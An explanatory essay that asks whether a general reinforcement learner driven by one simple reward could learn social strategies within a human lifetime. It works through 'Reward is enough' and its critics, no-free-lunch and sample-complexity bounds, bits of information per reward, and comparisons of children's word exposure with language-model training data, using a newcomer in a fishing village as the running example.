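# Could a general learner with one simple reward learn complex social strategies within a lifetime?

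## What is being asked, and how much experience does a lifetime hold?

People handle alliances, favours, reputation, deception and status with a skill that seems to take enormous practice, but each person has only one lifetime to practise. Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers disagree about where the skill comes from. Some think a general learner could acquire it from a simple reward. A general learner is a system that applies the same learning method to every subject. A simple reward is a single signal for one abstract outcome, such as winning, status or number of offspring, with nothing extra for the steps towards it. Others think no such learner could finish in time, and that people must also start with particular drives, a bias towards noticing faces and voices, some knowledge of what other people are, or a way of learning suited to social life. A third group agrees that fast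 learning needs foundations, but thinks people learn those too.

Suppose a woman moves to a fishing village. In her first weeks, one neighbour lends her a net, another tells her an unflattering story about the harbourmaster, and two families each let her know they would welcome her on their side of an old quarrel. She has to work out whose favours to return, whom to trust with a secret and which alliance to join. Nobody tells her whether she chose well. Some consequences come within minutes, such as a smile or a silence, while others come years later, when she needs a loan.

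### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from consequences. An agent makes decisions, and its environment is everything it has to deal with, which for the newcomer includes every other villager. At each step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. The agent's policy, or "strategy" in the technical sense, is its rule for what to do in each situation. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. "When the neighbour who lent the net asks for help, help nine times in ten" is a small piece of a policy.

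The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per encounter, a reward a hundred encounters away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Returning a favour can therefore be worth what the learner gives up today, even if the benefit comes next winter.

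An agent that waited for the final outcome before it learned anything would learn very slowly, so many methods also estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward likely to follow from it. A standard rule for updating the estimate is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the situation that comes next and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that helping a neighbour mend a boat leads to a friendly talk, and the talk leads to a share of the catch, worth 1. The newcomer expects nothing at first. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the first time round raises the value of the talk to 0.5 and leaves the mending at zero. The second time round the mending rises to 0.225, because it now leads to something she has learned to value. In this simplest version the value creeps backwards one link at a time, and a chain of twenty steps needs twenty repetitions before the first step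 looks any better than doing nothing. Other versions carry it back faster. Working out which earlier action deserves the credit for a later reward is the problem of credit assignment, and it is worst when the reward is sparse, arriving rarely or only after a long series of correct actions.

In this example, the share of the catch is a primary reward because the newcomer valued it before any learning. The newcomer's pleasure in the friendly talk is a learned expectation of reward. A general learner with one simple reward may acquire any number of such expectations, but it starts with only one primary reward.

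A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions or behaviours before seeing the evidence. For example, a newcomer to a group may assume that brothers take each other's side. If that assumption is right, it may save her a season of watching. Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of experience.

### Three claims that people run together

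Could the newcomer learn all she needs from one reward, say her eventual standing in the village? A "yes" can mean any of these:

1. The optimum claim: in a rich enough social world, the policy that earns the most reward is the socially skilled one.
2. The eventual claim: a general learner with enough experience would find that policy.
3. The lifetime claim: it would find the policy within the experience that one person gets.

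A reward can favour the right behaviour even when finding that behaviour could take far longer than a lifetime. For example, a combination lock rewards only the right combination, and someone who tries every combination will eventually open it. At five seconds a try, that takes at most 58 days with six digits, but up to 158,000 years with twelve.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known defence of simple rewards. Its four authors then worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. An agent with a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects may end up studying tides, persuading people to help and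 founding a company. Silver and colleagues explain social intelligence in the same way. Other agents are part of the environment, and an agent that can anticipate and influence them collects more reward, so an environment that calls for bluffing or hiding information will produce an agent that does both. All of this is the optimum claim. They grant that one could always invent a reward to fit a particular behaviour, but their claim is stronger, that ordinary rewards not designed for that purpose would produce much the same abilities.

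"Reward is enough" also conjectures that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its reward, any ability its environment repeatedly demands must "ultimately" appear. It cites AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and agents that learned Atari games and robotic gripping. It acknowledges that all of these tasks are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

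They don't promise that such agents will learn within a lifetime. They decline to offer "any theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of these agents, and say that the speed depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the inductive biases. To the worry that one reward signal gives too little information to learn from quickly, they answer that an agent can also learn values that serve as secondary signals, learn to predict what it will observe, and watch other agents. They also allow for a good deal of innate ability, since a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. On their account, natural selection for fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, may explain the state of a baby's brain, and trial and error with an internal reward may explain how that brain becomes an adult's. Someone who thinks that infants are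 born with a lot of social ability can accept nearly all of this, so it doesn't settle how much can be learned within a lifetime.

Two of the four, Silver and Sutton, returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They repeat that a single reward signal, optimised very effectively, may be enough for broadly capable intelligence, but admit that the agents of the 2010s, which mastered games and other simulated tasks, "did not leap the gap" to open-ended reality. Their newer example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. A person working through ten a day would need about 27,000 years to get through that many. AlphaProof is good evidence that learning from reward can achieve a great deal in one field, but it is weak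 evidence for the lifetime claim, even before allowing for the human proofs it started with.

### What the critics dispute

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that one number cannot represent everything an agent cares about. Several goals are usually combined into one number by a weighted sum, which cannot pick out every sensible compromise. Suppose the newcomer scores her options on loyalty and on gain. One alliance gives her 10 and 0, another gives 0 and 10, and staying friendly with both families gives 4 and 4. If her weights add up to 1, one of the alliances always totals at least 5 and beats the compromise, even though many people would prefer the compromise. It would win if she counted only the lower of each option's two scores. But Vamplew and colleagues say that other preferences cannot be expressed as a single number at all, such as a strict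 ranking in which no amount of gain makes up for any loss of loyalty. They think social life is full of such conflicts, as when someone wants to talk a friend into something today and keep the friend's trust for later.

Their objection is about which behaviour a reward can pick out, so it concerns the optimum claim and would apply equally to a learner with unlimited time. At one point they do mention speed, noting that an agent which builds internal rewards for events that tend to precede the external one gets feedback sooner and learns faster.

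Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a related limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They show that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action, not on what came before. In a village version of one of their cases, the newcomer has a secret and two friends. She may tell either friend or neither, but not both. For the three acceptable choices to be equally good, telling each friend must add no reward, but then telling both is equally good too. A small penalty for each telling would make telling both the worst choice, but the three acceptable choices would no longer be equal. The difficulty goes away if the current situation includes whom she has already told, as it would for anyone with a memory.

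Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal can be expressed as a reward added up over time. The agent must be able to compare every pair of outcomes, so a person who cannot compare justice with mercy fails this condition. Its preferences must not run in circles. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options must not change which one the agent prefers, and some gamble between a better and a worse outcome must be as good as a middling one. A further condition governs how putting the same event before two different futures changes the strength of the agent's preference between them. Bowling and colleagues separate the question of whether rewards can express all goals from the thesis of Silver and colleagues, which is about the abilities an agent develops by pursuing any one goal. For the newcomer, a reward for standing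 in the village is easy enough to write down, even if it leaves out some of what she cares about.

Another complaint is that the thesis is too loose to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" because its defenders offer no specific evidence and keep repeating that the observed solutions fit it. This criticism has some merit for the optimum claim, since a sufficiently flexible notion of reward will fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The lifetime claim is easier to test because it sets a numerical limit on experience.

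*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) comes closest to attacking the lifetime claim directly. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that learns everything it needs from a reward for cleanliness. Glukhov answers that the robot might get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children, and that nobody could let it discover by trial and error that killing is wrong, so it has to know some things beforehand. His second argument is about economic life. To learn how well a course of action turns out, a person has to try it many times. A person may try enough petty thefts or small business ideas in one life for that, but Glukhov doubts that one life provides enough cases to estimate rare disasters or to tell skill from luck. People therefore rely on rules of thumb, norms and customs. The newcomer with her secret has the same problem. If the village shuns gossips for good, she cannot learn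 the rule by breaking it a few hundred times. But a custom is something other people have already worked out, so the argument is stronger against solitary trial and error than it is for innate social knowledge.

### Where help can be built in

If bare trial and error is too slow, something has to speed it up. There are five places where the help could sit.

- It could be in the reward. The newcomer may find praise pleasant and exclusion painful from birth, and so get feedback long before the village makes up its mind about her. Abel and colleagues distinguish a reward that defines the task from rewards that serve as "bread crumbs" towards it.
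- It could be in perception and attention. If her eyes go to faces, and to who is looking at whom, she has much less to search through.
- She could start with knowledge, for instance that other people want things and act on what they believe.
- The learning method could treat social matters specially, so that one betrayal teaches her as much as fifty failed attempts at a knot.
- Other people could arrange her surroundings. A neighbour warns her about the harbourmaster, hands her small errands before large ones, and tells her what happened to the last person who talked too much.

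*Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post that shares its title with Glukhov's paper, argues that a single reward cannot feasibly handle some cases. Its example is a bird designed to learn to sing well through reward. The obvious plan is to reward the bird for better song. But the bird also has to decide how long to practise and how long to look for food, and a reward for singing well also encourages it to sing when it should be eating. Singing and eating compete for the bird's time, but the quality of a note has nothing to do with hunger, so it makes sense to train the choice between them and the quality of the song with separate signals.

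Each kind of help gives up a different part of the idea that a general learner with one simple reward is enough. Adding primary rewards gives up the simple reward, and adding a special method for social matters gives up the general learner. Biases in attention and innate knowledge keep both, but anyone who relies on them accepts that something must be built in. Help from other people gives up the least, since a general learner with one reward can take advice like anyone else. But somebody had to learn what is in that advice, so part of the learning shifts to other people.

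### The lifetime budget

Twenty years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 420 million seconds. This is an overestimate, since small children sleep much more than eight hours a day. It is also a poor guide to how much a person learns about alliances, because most of those seconds have no social consequences.

A more useful unit is the encounter that matters, such as a request granted or refused, a promise kept, or a joke that goes wrong. No source here gives a count, so the figure used here, ten a day, is an assumption. That makes 73,000 encounters over twenty years, while one a day would make 7,300 and a hundred a day would make 730,000. If the newcomer learned only whether each encounter had gone well or badly, 73,000 encounters would provide about nine kilobytes of feedback.

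The total also makes her position look better than it is. Spread over fifty people, 73,000 encounters in twenty years average fewer than 1,500 per person. The two families will want an answer within a year, when she will have had about 3,650 encounters with everybody combined, and she may choose sides in a serious quarrel only three or four times in her life. She gets a great deal more information from watching other people and listening to gossip, but little of it comes as reward of her own. Mathematics gives some exact answers about how many trials a learner needs when it starts out knowing nothing, but even without them, we can rule out a method that needs millions of trials, because she will never have that many.

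### Words heard and words read

Language allows a firmer comparison between human and machine experience, because researchers can count words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, puts children's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) also states that early exposure can reach tens of millions of words. For older children, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses about 100 million words by age thirteen, within a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases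 in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age.

These figures are less certain than they look. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* cites an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that infants get between a few hours and several thousand hours of speech a year, depending on what counts as input for learning. Still, no estimate for a whole childhood reaches billions of words.

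Language models learn from far more words than people do. Frank notes that even openly available models routinely train on trillions of words. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training text into years of human listening at a rate of 30,000 words a day. It counts each token (the word or piece of a word that a model reads as a unit) as roughly one word.

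| Training text | Tokens | Years of human input |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, smaller set | 10 million | 1 |
| BabyLM, larger set | 100 million | 9 |
| BERT | about 3.5 billion | 320 |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 730 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 9 trillion | 821,250 |

The last of these is a small model that Meta released in 2024. A rate of 30,000 words a day is 11 million a year, well above the BabyLM range. At the lower BabyLM rates, a person would need more than a million years to encounter as many words as the model was trained on. The model's training text was about 26,000 times the highest human estimate of 350 million words by college age, again counting a token as a word.

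Part of that excess went into learning things no child knows, such as several programming languages and an encyclopaedia's worth of facts. But the gap remains for grammar alone. *Reading Without a Reader* follows Pythia, a family of small research models, through training on about 230 billion words, over 2,000 times what a thirteen-year-old has heard. One model ended at 74% on a grammar test where guessing scores about 50%, and a larger one ended at 80%.

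Researchers disagree about how much we can infer about children from this. *Reading Without a Reader* treats the comparison as good only to an order of magnitude, since a child's input is interactive and comes with sights, sounds and a body, while the models read adult prose. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* lists what critics think the models lack: embodied interaction with other people, real-time feedback, and innate biases such as a readiness to detect hierarchical structure. These are the same as, or similar to, three of the five kinds of help, and we cannot tell from the size of the gap which one is responsible for it. A language model also gets much richer feedback than the newcomer in the village, because it learns by predicting the next word and is corrected at every word, while the newcomer gets only an occasional success or failure.

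Researchers have also trained models on no more language than a child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of BabyView, a set of videos from individual children between six and thirty-six months old. As the amount of data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. Results also varied a good deal from one child's data to another's. Knowing whom to trust is presumably closer to knowledge of the world than to grammar, so these results make it seem less likely that a model could learn social skill from a child's share of words alone. However, the transcripts leave out everything the child saw, and they contain far fewer words than a child hears in those years. The pooled BabyView corpus in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* holds only 4.67 million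 words.

Frank compared how vocabulary grows with input in children and in models. As children get older, they learn more new words from the same amount of speech, but the models don't improve in this way, even when trained on speech addressed to children. He suggests that children's growing efficiency may explain the gap between children and models. If he is right, a three-year-old learns more from the same speech than a two-year-old does, and a budget that counts every word or encounter equally undervalues the later ones.

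## How fast can a learner be if it starts with no knowledge?

The woman who moved to the fishing village arrived with years of knowledge about other people. Suppose she had arrived with no expectations about them. How long would she need to learn whom to trust and how to win people over? Some versions of this question have exact mathematical answers, which range from a few weeks to many lifetimes, depending on what she assumes at the start and how much feedback she gets on her choices.

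### No free lunch

The easiest case is prediction, where the newcomer judges people and then finds out whether she was right. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example about bowls of oatmeal that also works for neighbours. Suppose the newcomer knows three yes-or-no facts about each neighbour: whether he lends things, whether he gossips and whether he is a cousin of the harbourmaster. That makes eight kinds of neighbour. If each kind is either trustworthy or not, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules about whom to trust.

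She has found out about six of the eight kinds and has to guess the other two. Four of the 256 rules fit everything she has seen, one for each possible pair of answers for the remaining kinds. Whatever she guesses, she will be right about both kinds under one of these rules, right about one kind under two of them, and wrong about both under the fourth. If all the rules are equally likely, she will average 50%, the same as if she tossed a coin.

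David Wolpert proved the no free lunch theorem in the 1990s. It states that all learning methods, even perverse ones, do equally well on cases they have not seen when results are averaged over all possible rules, with every rule counting equally. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares a scientist who tests several methods on held-back data and picks the one that did best with a colleague who picks the one that did worst. Without some assumption about the world, there is no reason to expect the first scientist's choice to do better on new cases.

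The theorem covers only unseen cases, so the newcomer can still remember who has cheated her. It also doesn't show that all methods work equally well in practice, a claim Wolpert expressly declined to make in 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving every rule equal weight. If every rule is equally likely, the next kind of neighbour is always a fifty-fifty guess, however many kinds she has met, so the weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept a weaker conclusion, that any method working from data alone will do badly in some situation where another such method does well.

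Wolpert uses the equal weighting to show that a method's success depends on how well its assumptions match the problems it is applied to. He doesn't recommend the weighting either. He adds that although everyone believes the real world isn't uniformly random, this doesn't show which method suits it.

A learner with no prior therefore cannot generalise from the neighbours it has met to those it hasn't. If people learn social skill from experience, they must start with some prior. But the theorem sets no minimum size for that prior, and the prior need not be about people, so the theorem is a poor argument for innate social knowledge in particular.

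### How many examples it takes

A standard result shows how much a prior can save. Let |H| be the number of rules that the learner considers possible, ε the error rate it will accept, and δ the risk it will run of ending up with a worse rule than that. Suppose one of the candidate rules is correct, and the examples are a random sample of the people the learner will go on to meet. Then it can safely adopt any candidate that fits all its examples once it has seen

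m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

of them. The reasoning is short. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has a chance of less than e^(−εm) of fitting m examples by luck. With |H| candidates, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H| times that. Setting this product equal to δ gives the formula.

Suppose the newcomer now judges people by 20 yes-or-no cues and accepts a 10% error rate, with a 5% risk of doing worse. Twenty cues distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of people. If any rule is possible, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 candidate rules, and according to the formula, she needs about 7.3 million examples. At ten a day, collecting them would take her about 2,000 years.

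Suppose instead that she assumes the rule is a conjunction, such as "trust people who return what they borrow and don't gossip". A conjunction can require each cue, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, candidates. The formula now gives about 250 examples, which she could collect in 25 days. She saves all that time because of an assumption she made before she met anyone. If the assumption is false, she may find that no conjunction fits what she has seen, or adopt one that works badly.

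The number of candidates matters only through its logarithm, so a learner can consider a great many. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give an example from machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Someone could use a test set of 20,000 cases to choose the best of 100 million models and be more than 99% sure that the chosen model's measured accuracy was within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

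These numbers are sufficient, but a learner might need fewer. A lower bound comes from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the candidate rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain* (2017) describes a general trade-off in which the guarantee about new cases gets weaker as the functions a learner can learn get more complicated.

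If any rule is possible, the VC dimension equals the number of kinds of people, 1,048,576. If all kinds are equally common and a coin toss has decided whether each is trustworthy, the newcomer will on average misjudge half the kinds she hasn't met. A learner that makes at most 10% errors, with a 5% risk of doing arbitrarily badly, can average no more than 14.5% errors, so she can leave at most 29% of the kinds unmet. She therefore needs to meet at least 71% of them, which takes at least about 744,000 examples.

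The VC dimension of conjunctions is 20. It is at least 20 because a conjunction can reject any subset of twenty people who each lack a different good sign and have all the others. If it requires only the signs that the untrustworthy people lack, it rejects exactly those people. The same argument then gives a minimum of 15 examples.

| What the newcomer takes for granted | VC dimension | Examples she needs at the very least | Examples that are certainly enough |
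|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; any rule is possible | 1,048,576 | about 744,000 | about 7.3 million |
| The rule is a conjunction of cues | 20 | 15 | about 250 |

The minimum figures are for the mix of people that is hardest to learn from, so she may need fewer examples. But 744,000 examples is about ten times the 73,000 encounters she has in a lifetime, so without a prior, even a perfect method could not guarantee that she would finish in time. Both columns also understate the difficulty, because they assume that somebody tells her the truth about every person she judges and that nobody behaves differently because she is judging them.

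### Learning by trying things

A learner that depends on reward gets feedback only on the actions it takes. If the newcomer refuses a loan and her neighbour sulks, she doesn't find out what would have happened if she had agreed. When success depends on a series of choices, the number of possible sequences multiplies with each choice.

Suppose that winning over a reserved family takes fifteen steps, and at each step she can offer help, keep a distance or ask a favour. Only one sequence works, and the family shows no sign of approval until the end. There are 3¹⁵, or 14,348,907, possible sequences. If she tries them at random, she will need about 14.3 million attempts on average. Even if a complete attempt counts as a single encounter, that is nearly 200 times her twenty-year budget. If she never repeated a failed sequence, the average would halve, to nearly 100 times her budget.

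But if she gets a signal after each correct step, she needs at most three tries per step, or 45 altogether. The problem is otherwise the same, but she finishes sooner because she can solve each step separately. A reward for each correct step would give her this signal, but whoever set the rewards would have to know the steps already.

The lock is an extreme case, but there are general lower bounds for any finite decision problem, meaning one with a limited number of situations and actions. With a discount factor of γ, the number of trials that any method needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

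S × A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and ε the shortfall in total reward that the learner will accept. This holds even if the learner can put itself in any situation at will. Halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples the number of trials. Patience costs even more, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by a thousand. Twenty yes-or-no cues and three possible actions make 3.1 million combinations of situation and action. Trying each of them only once would use up 43 lifetime budgets.

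People describe a situation by a few features that matter, rather than treating a million kinds of people as a million unrelated cases. Researchers call such a description a representation. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) asked whether a good representation is enough for fast learning. They gave the learner the representation from the start and exact knowledge of where every action would lead, so it only had to discover which outcomes brought a reward.

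Du and colleagues prove that the number of attempts a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when a simple formula applied to its representation gives the best policy exactly. Their hard case is a tree of two-way choices with a reward at a single tip. Suppose the newcomer faces fifteen such choices, and her representation tells her which option is bold and which is cautious. The best policy is then a list of fifteen words, such as "bold, cautious, cautious, bold…". She knows the answer has this form, but she can't check one word at a time because only the complete correct list earns the reward, so she may have to try all 32,768 lists.

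They prove something similar for a learner that estimates values. Such a learner may still need exponentially many attempts even if its representation predicts the value of every situation with only a small error. But earlier work shows that a reasonable number of attempts is enough if the representation predicts the values perfectly and chance plays no part.

They also compare learning from reward with imitation. A learner that can watch an expert needs far fewer examples, and the number no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. In the lock example, the newcomer would only have to see one other outsider win over the family.

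### How much one reward tells her

It is also possible to measure how much a learner gets out of each attempt. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. An attempt that succeeds half the time provides 1 bit. At one success in ten the figure is 0.47, and at one in 1,000 it is only 0.011, because the learner already expected to fail. At that rate the newcomer's 73,000 encounters would give her about 830 bits, enough to store roughly a hundred characters of text. Her first try at the lock would provide less than two millionths of a bit, while the combination takes nearly 24 bits to write down.

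The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula in *bits per sample* to compare learning from reward with learning from the right answer. Suppose a language model must complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a chance of 1 in 100,000. If it sees the right word, it gains almost 17 bits. If it hears only "wrong" after each incorrect guess, it will need about 100,000 guesses. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, an informal test with 60 training runs, had models memorise one value out of N. It reports support for the same prediction, that a model needs a constant number of rounds when it sees the answer and a number proportional to N when it learns only whether it was right.

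People debated this arithmetic in 2025 because AI companies had begun to rely more on reinforcement learning. A company first trains a language model to predict text (pretraining), then trains it further with rewards, for instance for solving mathematics problems. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) points out how little the model can learn at this second stage. Under the usual method, policy gradient, the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in failures. The reward enters each update as a single number that sets the sign and size of the change. All the information in the update about which behaviour earns reward comes from that number. If the reward is simply pass or fail, each attempt provides at most one bit of this information, regardless of the length of the attempt or the size of the model.

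They estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through 5.3 million attempts, which would have given it at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 660 kilobytes. Their experiments fit the estimate. When they trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, adjusting 3 million added parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion. They also note that a model that never succeeds learns nothing, because every attempt has the same result.

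In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on hard problems, it may produce between 10,000 and a million tokens before it receives one bit. He cites the writer Steve Newman's warning that a model trained on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month. Many of the newcomer's alliances would take more than a month to succeed or fail.

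Ord calls these figures ceilings and adds that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a plan worked is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom is. *sft v rl* (2025) collects replies from other researchers who looked for ways around the limit. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a success with odds of one in a million should change the learner much more than a success with odds of one in ten. This is true, since the rare success carries about 20 bits and the common one about 3, but the learner needs a million attempts, on average, to get the rare one. Susan Zhang replied that the limit of one bit comes from giving a single pass-or-fail reward at the end, and that rewards along the way would lift it. That would help the newcomer too, but the reward would no longer be simple.

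Patel suggests keeping the learner's success rate near one half, where each result is most informative. A teacher can do this by setting gradually harder tasks. An opponent about as strong as the learner has the same effect, which is how Patel explains why self-play has worked so well in games. The reward can stay simple in both cases, but somebody has to supply the tasks or the opponents.

Even so, reinforcement learning works very well on language models. Beren Millidge describes models that go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he argues that this is because the few bits from reward are all relevant to the task. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most are irrelevant to it. As evidence, he notes that training a model to predict the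 text of its own successful attempts provides many more bits but works less well than rewarding it for success.

Millidge calls the argument speculative, but it fits what Schulman and Thinking Machines say about learners that never succeed. He argues that reward can quickly teach a learner things only a few bits away from what it already knows, but cannot teach it a language from scratch. He applies the same reasoning to the earlier agents that learned Atari games from nothing. They needed vast amounts of play, while a person picks up such a game in minutes because they have already learned to see and act. Likewise, a newcomer who understands people could adapt to the village with very little feedback, but the woman with no expectations would need far more, as the Atari agents did.

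### How much the limits matter in practice

These lower bounds describe worst cases. They show that every method does badly on some problem of a given size, but not that such problems occur in ordinary life. Most of what the newcomer has to learn is probably easier than the lock. An approach that works with one neighbour usually works with similar neighbours, and an almost perfect attempt at friendship tends to go better than a terrible one. Du and colleagues reply that their hard cases are not unusual, because almost any representation chosen at random leaves their tree just as hard to search. This shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on a peculiar choice of representation, but it doesn't show that social rewards are found only at a single tip of a tree, and a good deal of experience suggests that they aren't.

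Another reply is that a learner takes in much more than rewards. Suppose that in the lock, a wrong step visibly ends the conversation. The newcomer still gets no reward until the family accepts her. But if she habitually seeks out new situations, she will notice which options lead somewhere new and which end the conversation. That brings the number of tries back down to 45 without anyone adding a reward for the steps in between.

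A person can learn far more from what she hears than from whether she succeeds. If she hears 30,000 words a day and learns three bits from each, in line with Ord's figure for pretraining, she takes in 90,000 bits a day, while ten encounters with a pass-or-fail result give her at most ten bits. Patel makes the same point about an entrepreneur starting another company. She learned a great deal from her last one, but very little of that came from whether it succeeded or failed. Schulman and Thinking Machines accept that their limit may hold only for policy gradient methods, since an agent that also learns to predict its observations could learn much more from each attempt.

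This reply weakens the lifetime estimates more than the appeal to worst cases does, because it holds even if the social world is as intricate as a lock. But it has limits. Most of those 90,000 bits are about the weather and the price of fish, and a learner with no prior can't tell in advance which of them will help her decide whom to trust. Watching also shows her only what happens to other people, so if she sees a respected elder refuse a favour without any consequences, she still doesn't know what would happen if a stranger refused one.

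The remaining reply is that a learner needs a prior, but it doesn't have to be about any particular subject. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity may be enough. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data, and find that real datasets compress well. If every possible dataset were equally likely, almost none could be compressed, and learning would fail, as the no free lunch theorem implies.

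Neural networks seem to have a matching bias towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks still predicted well, although the images had no spatial structure to use. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences generated by more complex formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced simple repetitive sequences much more often than expected by chance.

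A preference of this kind adds very few examples to what the learner needs. In the formula for the number of examples, it replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P), where P is the weight that the learner gives to the correct rule at the start. Suppose that the newcomer considers every possible rule about her 20 cues, but puts half the weight on conjunctions, shared equally among them. If the truth is a conjunction, she needs about 257 examples, only seven more than if she had considered nothing but conjunctions. If it isn't, she can still learn it, though that may take millions of examples. Simple rules also suit a learner who gets little feedback. A conjunction of 20 cues takes 32 bits to write down, while an arbitrary rule takes over a million, fourteen times as many as she could get from 73,000 pass-or-fail results.

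Wolpert objects that arguments from simplicity assume a prior in favour of simple problems and then show that methods suited to simple problems do well. He is right about what anyone can prove without assumptions. But his objection matters less for a child, because a prior that happens to fit the world will help whether or not anybody can justify it.

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence from Goldblum and colleagues is about prediction. With the lock, a learner that preferred simplicity would try the simplest sequences first, so it would find the right one almost at once if that were something like offering help fifteen times in a row. The preference would not help if the family wanted fifteen particular things in no obvious order.

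How simple a rule is also depends on the terms the learner uses to describe the world. The newcomer's conjunctions were short because she started with 20 useful cues, such as whether someone returns what he borrows. A baby starts with light, sound and touch, and in those terms "trust people who return what they borrow" is an extremely long rule. It becomes short only for someone who already has the ideas of a person, a loan and a promise.

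## What makes social strategies harder to learn than other skills?

Suppose the newcomer already has the concepts of a person, a loan and a promise, so the rules she needs are short. Learning to deal with her neighbours will still involve difficulties that learning to tie a knot doesn't.

One reason social strategies are harder to learn is that other people adapt to the learner. She might find that a compliment gets her a good berth from the harbourmaster, but by the fourth compliment he has stopped listening. What the first three taught her was true at the time. The formulas for how many examples a learner needs assume that future cases resemble past ones, but here her own behaviour changes the future cases.

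People's intentions are also hidden. The neighbour who lent her a net may be kind, may want her on his side in the quarrel, or may hope that she'll mend it. Each motive calls for a different response, but the loan looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, she has to remember what he did before and watch what he does next.

The events that matter most are rare. If one secret in fifty leads to a betrayal, a learner who shares fifty secrets has a 36% chance of never being betrayed, and she may then conclude that everyone in her village is discreet.

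Social consequences can arrive very late. Suppose a learner is refused a loan because of a careless remark she made at a wedding three years earlier. At ten encounters a day, she has had about 11,000 encounters since the remark, and any of them could have caused the refusal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per encounter, the lost loan has almost no weight at the time of the wedding. A factor of 0.9999 would preserve about a third of its weight, but a learner with that factor may need far more trials.

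Some experiments with social strategies also do lasting harm. A learner can untie a bad knot and start again, but if she cheats a friend to see what happens, she may lose the friend and get a reputation as a cheat.

Some of these problems occur outside social life too. Farmers wait months for results, and climbers can't learn about falling by trial and error. But unlike crops or rock, other people can work out what a learner is planning and change their behaviour in response. In his *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Max Kleiman-Weiner adds that people rarely meet exactly the same social situation twice, so even a long memory contains few exact precedents.

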